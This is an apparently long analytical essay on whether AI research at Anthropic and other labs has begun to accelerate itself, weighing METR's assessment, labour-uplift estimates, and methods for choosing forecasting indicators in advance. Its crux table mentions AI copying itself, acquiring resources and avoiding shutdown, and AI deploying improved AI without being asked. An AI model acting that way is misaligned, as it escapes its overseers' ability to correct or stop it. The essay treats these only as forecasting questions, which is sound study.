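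The last ten points on the ability scale add only seven percentage points to the test score, so near the maximum score, a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated ability. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The spacing of the scale is also partly a choice. Test results alone can't establish that going from 88% to 95% is as much progress as going from 73% to 88%. A different assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks can stretch or compress the top of the scale, so the same results may look like acceleration or a steady trend.

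### About twice as fast

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore more appropriate for an estimate based on the benchmarks alone, and its lower end is almost no acceleration.

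The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the later rise an artefact and 1.4 probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make a scale based partly on rivals' models a poor fit for Anthropic's.

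The newest internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, and made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change of pace.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

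METR is less certain that AI caused the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. AI was still not making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

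### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

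METR saw the redacted material and took it into account, so the redactions don't mean that its verdict rests on evidence picked to support it. But nobody else can check how METR weighed that material, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have read the same records and arrived at 1.4, or at 40% for AI's share.

METR's reading deserves some trust because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, so it is probably not just repeating what the company would like people to hear. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because the sample was small and the answers were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that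 it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's own statements are a better example of selective disclosure. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company reportedly thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's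 July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

It's hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would bias what it releases, because the company might want to look fast to investors but cautious to regulators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

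### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more. Each step of her estimate relies on an assumption.

Cotra first assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so all of the speed-up must come from software. If software used to account for half of progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

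She then assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function and that experiment compute has not risen above its old trend. Under these assumptions, software progress speeds up with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI must supply more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months would be about ten, but calls the figure very uncertain.

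Cotra's final adjustment depends on r, the returns to software research. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, and a labour uplift of 6 has made it improve about 2.4 times as fast for three months. Software is then about 1.5 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend. Holding the new pace takes a labour uplift of about 9 if r is 2 for labour and compute combined, or about 13 if r is 1, and her figure falls between them.

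Uplift here means a gain in employees' speed, which is worth more than the same proportional gain in headcount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as one that leaves a company indifferent between having AI and having employees who, without it, do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even that much.

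Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. That number comes from informal polls in October about the best internal model, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value. Applying the same ratio to the 12-fold figure would give a 5.6- to 8-fold gain in value, which is still large and roughly what Cotra's second step requires.

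Cotra regards METR's findings as the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, because the gains could compound. On her assumptions, including that software accounts for half of progress, going from twice the old pace of progress to four times would require software to improve seven times as fast as before, up from three. Labour uplift would then have to rise from 9 to 49, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and a 12-fold one in October. If uplift really tripled in those seven months and kept growing at that rate, it would go from 9 to 49 in about 11 months. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

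But the same arithmetic also gives sceptics some support. If researchers have become ten times as productive and progress has only doubled, a lot of extra labour adds relatively little progress. Cotra's forecast is alarming only if labour uplift keeps growing at its recent rate, and the evidence for that rate is two polls that used different methods.

### How much of the speed-up came from extra compute

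The step most open to challenge is the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test would buy more chips to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

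If AI multiplies effective labour by K and the price of compute stays the same, the company does best by multiplying its research compute by K too. Software then improves K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and 55% of the credit goes to AI and 45% to compute. Dividing the 80% that METR assigned to AI in the same proportion gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

Tadepalli's argument also changes how much labour uplift we should infer. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, either directly or by making extra compute worth buying, and that software used to account for half of progress. It leaves out Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

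| Overall pace, compared with before | Software speed-up linked to AI | Labour uplift if research compute stayed on trend (Cotra) | Labour uplift if research compute rose with it (Tadepalli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 16 | 4.0 |

METR's central estimate of 1.9 is therefore consistent with a labour uplift of either 6 or 2.4, depending on how many chips Anthropic gave its researchers. The uncertainty in the benchmarks matters just as much, because if the figure is 1.4 instead of 1.9, even Cotra's method gives a labour uplift of less than 3.

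Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, includes some support from METR's interviews, in which one researcher was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. The summary also identifies the weakest point in Tadepalli's argument, the assumption that the price of compute is constant. Anthropic can get more research compute only by buying chips in a tight market or by taking them from training and customers, and both become more expensive the more it does them. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI's part of the joint effect reaches 80% if each doubling of research compute makes the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. In that case, Anthropic would have increased its research compute by less than a third as much, in proportional terms, as a constant price would justify. Tadepalli thinks a company that worries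 constantly about its chips would have managed a larger increase in a year, which seems plausible but hardly certain.

Some of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them useful, then there would have been no acceleration without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole combined effect. But the definition of self-sustaining acceleration excludes progress that depends on faster growth in hardware. Without the extra chips, a labour uplift of 2.4 would have made software improve 1.6 times as fast and AI as a whole 1.3 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's doubled pace includes a much smaller speed-up that could sustain itself.

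### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be Anthropic's monthly research compute since early 2024, excluding compute for final training runs and for serving customers. If research compute stayed on its old trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If it rose to more than twice that trend, Cotra's estimate of labour uplift is much too high.

Anthropic's total compute spending can't show whether research has received more compute than its old trend would predict, because the company could move chips to research from other work without changing the total. The total has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, research would have 2.4 times as much compute as the trend predicts if it were only about eight months ahead.

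METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next 12 months. This doesn't help to choose between Cotra and Tadepalli, because there would be no bottleneck if Anthropic could simply add more compute. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have provided some of the missing figures.

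Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how the company allocates its compute, how much research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents, and it includes a snapshot of each. A snapshot taken after the acceleration began can't show whether the allocation changed, so the company would have to publish figures going back at least to 2024.

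A randomised trial comparing older and newer models, like METR's pilot, would also help distinguish Cotra's account from Tadepalli's, since Cotra expects a labour uplift of about tenfold and Tadepalli's argument requires only two- or threefold. The trial would have to keep each team's compute fixed and cover ordinary research, including choosing what to try, because a large gain in coding speed alone would be consistent with both accounts.

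### Other companies and the public index

Rival companies have capable coding agents too. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, we should expect to see some acceleration elsewhere.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

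The two statements could both be true. As ideas get harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same pace. Frequent releases can also divide the same progress into smaller steps. Or something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Neither has had an outside check like METR's, so an outsider should give some weight to the steady index and very little to the interview.

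OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much it uses AI. The share of its research compute that runs AI for coding rose 100-fold, but it may have started so small that the rise barely affected the pace of research. That would fit Naam's view that the company's self-improvement loop is weak.

Epoch AI's public index shows how fast the best models from any company are improving. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the top score had risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. That is hard to reconcile with a general acceleration beginning in late 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, which is too little to establish a faster one.

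### Explanations other than AI

The best rival explanation, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series of posts begun in 2024), is that Anthropic may simply have adopted OpenAI's training methods on a large scale a year later. Scores on the public index began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the pace of the best models roughly doubled rather than quadrupled. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

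METR's confidence about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can improve its models faster by moving the same compute to a more productive method. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI has since become the main cause. nostalgebraist sees an approximately straight line after the break, so for METR to be right, the effect of the earlier factors must have faded roughly as fast as AI's contribution grew. This could happen, because a new training method often produces its largest gains early. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might show it, but from the public evidence it looks like a coincidence.

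If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's pace in 2027 should stay at about twice the old rate, or fall as the easy gains from the method run out. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should rise again.

Money and staff may also have contributed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But both were already growing quickly in the reference period, so they explain a change of pace only if they grew faster than before or Anthropic used them better. Revenue growth makes this more likely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Their combined revenue has grown at a rising rate as Anthropic's share of it increased, which can happen without either company speeding up. An industry's best score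 can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader.

If companies are tuning their models to benchmarks, the acceleration on the index would be real but narrower than it appears. In its April study, Epoch AI compared four measures of progress. The public index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index had all sped up, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. A straight line, meaning steady progress, was the best fit for the fourth, which is based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their models for those conditions. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. But the result fits the pattern in which AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can check and that companies choose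 to train for.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the reference period. Suppose Anthropic's index now rises 15 points a year. If it rose eight points a year before October 2025, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9. If that growth was unusually slow and the normal rate would have been ten points a year, the factor is 1.5. METR says that unusually slow growth before late 2025 could have inflated its estimate, and the lower figure it gets from all developers' models supports this possibility.

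### How far each view should move

METR's verdict is more likely if self-sustaining acceleration is coming by 2046, but it is plausible even if it isn't. The forecaster who gives acceleration 20%, steady progress 50% and a plateau 30% might put the chance of such a verdict by the end of 2026 at 30% under acceleration, 18% under steady progress and 8% under a plateau. The first figure is low because in most futures with acceleration, it begins years later. The likelihood ratio for acceleration against the other two outcomes combined is about 2.1. Updating on the verdict raises acceleration to 34%, leaves steady progress at about 52% and cuts a plateau to 14%. Someone who has already taken the time horizons and the staff polls into account should update less. Cotra's analysis and the press reports don't change the ratio, since they all depend on METR's findings.

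People with different views would have expected different things, so they should not all change their estimates by the same amount. The starting estimates and probabilities below are again rough guesses.

| View | Estimate before | Probability of METR's verdict if acceleration is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sets the date | 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 36% |
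| Returns to research decide | 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Bottlenecks keep progress gradual | 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 25% |
| No fact will give clear warning | 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 24% |

Sceptics should change their estimates most, since Naam had seen no sign of acceleration only two months before METR's verdict. They can still argue that the public index is steady and that new training methods may have caused a single burst of progress, so the ratio is 3 rather than 10.

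Forecasters who focus on returns to research (r) have less reason to change their estimates. They already expected AI to speed up research, and a doubled pace doesn't show whether r is above 1. They need to know whether the next doubling will take less time than the last, which they can't infer from a single change of slope.

Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against treating the size of training runs as the best guide to when self-optimising AI will arrive. If Tadepalli is right, though, forecasters who track hardware should centre their forecasts on compute used for research instead.

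People who expect no clear warning were partly right. The evidence appeared about a year after the pace changed, most of the detail is secret, and well-informed readers disagree about the cause. But METR detected a change from inside the company while people were still doing much of the research, so an early warning is possible when a company lets evaluators in.

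## Methods for choosing the evidence in advance

Forecasters who decided how much METR's verdict should count only after seeing it could easily have picked probabilities that left their opinion unchanged. Writing the probabilities down first makes this harder. It also forces forecasters to choose which facts to watch, and the facts that get the most attention are often not the ones that would change an estimate most.

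### Mapping what depends on what

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes looking for milestones that many later advances depend on. It calls these canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Researchers first interview experts from several fields to collect possible milestones. Experts best answer questions about things they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the steps towards human-level AI, but can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and the interviewer can turn each limit into a milestone. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow further progress on B. Finally, they pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, and any that lie on the only route to something important.

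For a trial run, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The interviewees had described what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful mental work. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the map illustrates the method but doesn't represent the experts' joint opinion. On their map, forming abstract concepts leads to reasoning about things that can't be observed, which in turn leads to reasoning about causes. They found three canaries:

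- breaking an input into separate parts that can be recombined, which they thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation all relied on
- flexible memory, which would allow AI to keep learning and to revise old interpretations
- recognising things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

These milestones would be hard to use as indicators because nobody has said, for example, how flexible a memory must be to count. More fundamentally, the number of arrows leaving a milestone is not a likelihood ratio. If everyone already expects flexible memory by 2030, its arrival should barely change anyone's estimate, however much it unlocks. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the milestones. Splitting "mathematical reasoning" into algebra, geometry and proof could add two outgoing arrows to each milestone it depends on.

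Cremer and Whittlestone expect such maps to need revision, and would set a low bar for canaries because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed warning. They also acknowledge that a canary could come too late for a response, and that a good map might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

The method is probably most useful for finding candidate evidence. A map of AI research might show that proposing ideas, choosing a research direction and working unsupervised for weeks all depend on judging which experiments are worth running. That would be a good reason to test AI's judgement early, but someone would still have to estimate how much a good result should change the forecast.

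### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute starts from the estimate instead. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed three superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record of short-term predictions) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results. The study concerned human extinction caused by AI by 2100, but the procedure would also work for self-optimising AI.

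Each interview took about an hour and usually went as follows:

1. The expert estimated the probability of the outcome.
2. The expert named events that might happen by a near date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. Each had to be at least 10% likely.
3. The expert chose the best event and gave a new estimate, assuming that it had happened.
4. The expert repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly strong signs.

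The result is a conditional tree, in which each event is a fork and the final estimate depends on which events happen. The institute's staff turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

The interviews had some problems that anyone repeating them could avoid. Experts tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, and the standard dates were too late for those who expected powerful AI soon. The interviewers also thought afterwards they should have asked how likely each event was, as well as how much it would change the estimate.

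Five people who knew the worried experts' views well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative, but the experts rated the questions these five chose no higher than the rest. A question about AI making purchases on its own had scored poorly in the first round and was in the final list only because the staff had drawn it at random, but the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

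### Value of information

An indicator is worth watching if it has a reasonable chance of changing the estimate by a reasonable amount. The institute combines the two in one formula:

value of information = p × D(estimate if the event happens) + (1 − p) × D(estimate if it does not)

D(new) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Here p is the probability of the event and "old" is the current estimate. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. To make scores comparable, the institute divides each by the highest possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning the final outcome.

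*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks an event is 35% likely, and her estimate would rise to 28% if it happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the value of finding out whether it happens is 0.0045, or about 2% of the maximum. The best questions for the worried forecasters in the study scored close to this.

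McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to compare questions from the trees with the AI questions with the most users on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. For later dates, the tree questions were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best tree question scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

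The ninefold advantage probably overstates what the interviews achieved. The institute had selected most of the tree questions because they scored well in the first round, partly with the same eight superforecasters, but it chose the platform questions for their popularity. Single extreme answers also shifted the averages a lot. And most of the platform questions were about the pace of AI progress, which may reveal little about extinction but quite a lot about self-sustaining acceleration. Asking people what would change their minds still probably works better than picking popular questions, since people often follow a question out of interest in the event itself.

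### Ranking two signs

A simpler measure of value is the expected squared change in the estimate. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight.

Sign A was that AI agents run most of the experiments at the leading AI companies by the end of 2030. Sign B was that, by the same date, some company's models have improved faster and faster for two years without faster growth in its hardware or research staff. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the calculations are:

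sign A: 0.66 × (0.27 − 0.20)² + 0.34 × (0.06 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.010

sign B: 0.12 × (0.67 − 0.20)² + 0.88 × (0.14 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.030

Sign B is therefore worth roughly three times as much as sign A, although it is far less likely to appear. Nearly 90% of B's value comes from the possibility that it appears. About two-thirds of A's value comes from the possibility that it does not appear. B is the better choice for someone who can investigate only one of them, unless A is much easier to check.

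| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing | 66% | 12% |
| Expected squared change | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Share of the maximum squared change (0.16) | 6% | 19% |
| Share of the maximum on the institute's measure | 8% | 15% |

The institute's measure ranks the signs in the same order but makes B only about twice as valuable, because it gives more weight to changes among low probabilities, such as the fall from 20% to 6% if sign A doesn't appear. The institute prefers this weighting because many of its forecasters started well below 1%, where even a tenfold rise produces a tiny squared change.

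Both signs score higher than the best question from the trees, which is a reason to doubt the probabilities invented for the signs. A sign seen in 2030 should be better evidence about 2046 than about 2100, but real indicators are rarely as good as sign B.

### Looking for cruxes between two camps

The institute's other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

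The participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast, and wrote four others in more detail, meant to take about an hour each. The table shows a selection, with the worried group's median before the sceptics'. The last column is the expected reduction in disagreement between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic, on the institute's logarithmic scale. A negative figure means they should expect to disagree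 more.

| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it does not | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 23%, 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Without being asked, AI writes and deploys AI that is better at writing AI | 10%, 2% | 30%, 0.21% | 21%, 0.1% | 1.6% |
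| The compute needed to match the best score on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.3% | 23%, 0.1% | 1.4% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.1% | 25%, 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 24%, 0.1% | −1.6% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | 32%, 0.1% | −10.3% |

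Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person. The best crux, METR's finding, would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of participants who started 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, and if it didn't, the gap would narrow to about 19. The expected narrowing comes from the worried participant becoming slightly less worried after years without the finding.

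Two forecasters who want to settle a dispute should look for a crux that one considers more likely than the other does. Each forecaster's expected update is zero, so learning whether the event happened can narrow the average gap between their estimates, in percentage points, only if they disagreed about its probability. This pair did disagree, putting METR's finding at 15% and 31.5%.

The two cruxes closest to self-optimising AI did poorly, but this is weak evidence that they would do poorly in a forecast of acceleration. Both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and disagreed mainly about whether it would be deadly. The thresholds were also extreme. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 100-fold drop in a month equals more than four years of progress, so not seeing one is almost no evidence against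 acceleration.

The mathematics question shows how an impressive event can change estimates little. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. This appears to meet the criterion, but in 2023 neither group thought such a proof should change its estimate much.

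For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics chose superforecasters and the worried group chose safety researchers. These choices are sensible, since trusted people would probably change their minds for good reasons, but they don't identify the facts that would persuade them. Anyone who counts both the facts and the change of mind is also likely to count the same evidence twice.

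### Wording that two people can read differently

Vague questions make disagreements look larger or smaller than they are. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may read "AI resists being shut down" and picture a system holding out against a government, while a sceptic pictures a program that only technically meets the definition. The two could give very different conditional estimates even if they would react the same way to any particular event. One participant complained that the answer to another question depended so much on who judged it that his forecast was "essentially meaningless".

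In the crux about AI writing better AI, it isn't clear how much better the new software has to be, or whether an agent acts "without being asked" if engineers have given it standing permission to improve its own tools. Forecasters could argue about both points after the event, when each would have a preferred answer.

The staff who wrote the tree questions tried to avoid such arguments by imagining cases in which a question would resolve wrongly. One expert had suggested the arrival of AI that plans and has strategic awareness, as Joe Carlsmith defines those terms. The final question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed, with a panel of experts to decide if he was unavailable. This version is much easier to resolve, but it partly measures Carlsmith's opinions.

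### Estimates that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration a 20% chance, thinks a sign is 50% likely, and says the sign would raise the estimate to 60%. These numbers can't all be right, because they imply a 30% chance of both the sign and acceleration, which is more than the 20% chance of acceleration overall. In general, the probability of the sign multiplied by the estimate if it appears can't exceed the current estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

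Forecasters can avoid this kind of error by estimating how likely the sign is if acceleration is coming and how likely it is if not. Any two such probabilities are consistent with any starting estimate. But people may find it harder to imagine 2030 in a world where acceleration begins in 2041 than to say how worried a headline would make them. This approach also doesn't solve the problem of signs that depend on each other. To learn the combined effect of four signs, the institute had to ask its superforecasters about all 16 combinations.

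Conditional estimates can also change with a little more thought. One question concerned two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. If the disasters happened, the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% in quick forecasts, but fell to 17% after about an hour's work. Both answers are defensible, because such disasters would suggest that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. But in the tree study, experts expected a different kind of warning to raise the risk. When a reader asked about this, the institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not have expected that warning to prompt a useful response.

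It helps to tell forecasters whether to treat an event as a cause or as evidence. A law restricting AI research would probably slow progress, but its passage might also be evidence that progress had been alarmingly fast. When forecasters use an event as an indicator, their estimates should account for everything it would reveal.

Even careful conditional estimates may not predict how people will revise their views. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but six of them lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six gave growing attention to AI policy as a reason. The institute hopes to check whether its forecasters update as they said they would as the questions resolve in 2030.

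### Measures that become targets

An indicator can become less useful once people have a reason to influence it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. AI companies already train for benchmarks, and if regulators treated the share of code written by AI as a warning sign, companies could change how they counted it.

Such pressure makes a sign more likely to appear when the hypothesis is false. Suppose a sign has a probability of 0.5 if acceleration is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. Seeing it would raise a 20% estimate to 56%. Now suppose that in 30% of the cases where the sign would not have appeared naturally, some company produces it for show. The two probabilities become 0.65 and 0.37, and seeing the sign raises the estimate only to 31%.

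Companies are less tempted to game the results if the rule is public but the test tasks are private, or if outside evaluators choose the tasks after a company has finished its model. Combining measures that are hard to fake together also helps. For example, a company can easily inflate its count of merged code, but it would find it much harder to speed up its models' improvement on hidden tests while outsiders check its compute use.

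### A worked indicator

The indicator below is a stricter version of sign B. Its probabilities are rough guesses and apply only if someone will be able to collect the data.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | AI progress at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind speeds up two years running, without faster growth in that company's compute or research staff |
| Resolution criterion | On one fixed scale, the company's best models improve at least 25% faster in 2028 than in 2027, and at least 25% faster in 2029 than in 2028. On every other scale that fits the test results about as well, each year is still faster than the one before. Research compute, training compute and research staff each grow by no larger a percentage in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027 |
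| Data source | A published assessment by an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal records, including the date when most staff could first use each model |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 |
| Void if | No such assessment of any of the three companies covers all three years |
| Probability if self-sustaining acceleration begins by the end of 2046 | 0.20 |
| Probability if it does not | 0.03 |
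| Update if the event happens | From 20% to 63% |
| Update owed if it does not | From 20% to 17% |

Most of the criterion is meant to prevent arguments like those over Anthropic's speed-up. METR's estimate varied widely with its assumptions about task difficulty, so the speed-up must appear on every reasonable scale. Requiring two increases in a row makes it less likely that a single new training method explains both. If a company could meet the criterion by giving its researchers many more chips, meeting it would not show that the company's progress was self-sustaining.

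The 0.20 is the product of two guesses. If acceleration comes by 2046, the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that it will have begun by early 2028, and a two-thirds chance that the assessment would then detect it. The 0.03 allows for two lucky bursts in a row or a measurement error. Publishing these probabilities lets people who start from other estimates calculate their own updates. Someone who had already moved to 34% after METR's verdict, and still accepted both probabilities, would move to 77% if the event happened and 30% if it didn't.

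A negative result lowers the estimate by only three percentage points, but the forecaster should still make the update as soon as nobody can meet the criterion. This could be as early as 2029, if assessments of all three companies show no speed-up in 2028. Without a written commitment, a forecaster could easily ignore such a small change, and one who ignored negative results on ten independent indicators of this strength would stay at 20% when they should have fallen to about 4%.

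Unlike a negative result, a void result should leave the estimate at 20% if the companies' willingness to admit evaluators is unrelated to acceleration. If a company that was accelerating would be more secretive, a void result should raise the estimate slightly.

The indicator's expected squared change is about 0.012, a little more than sign A's. A looser version might require a speed-up in only one year, with probabilities of 0.35 if acceleration is coming and 0.15 if it isn't. This event would be about three times as likely as the original, but the expected squared change would fall to 0.007 because a one-year speed-up is much easier to explain without acceleration.

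These values assume that a suitable assessment will exist. If the chance of one is only 50%, the stricter indicator is worth about 0.006, which is less than sign A. If one of the three companies committed now to admitting evaluators every year until 2030, the indicator's value could therefore nearly double, which is probably a larger gain than adjusting its thresholds would bring.

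## How signs named in advance have turned out

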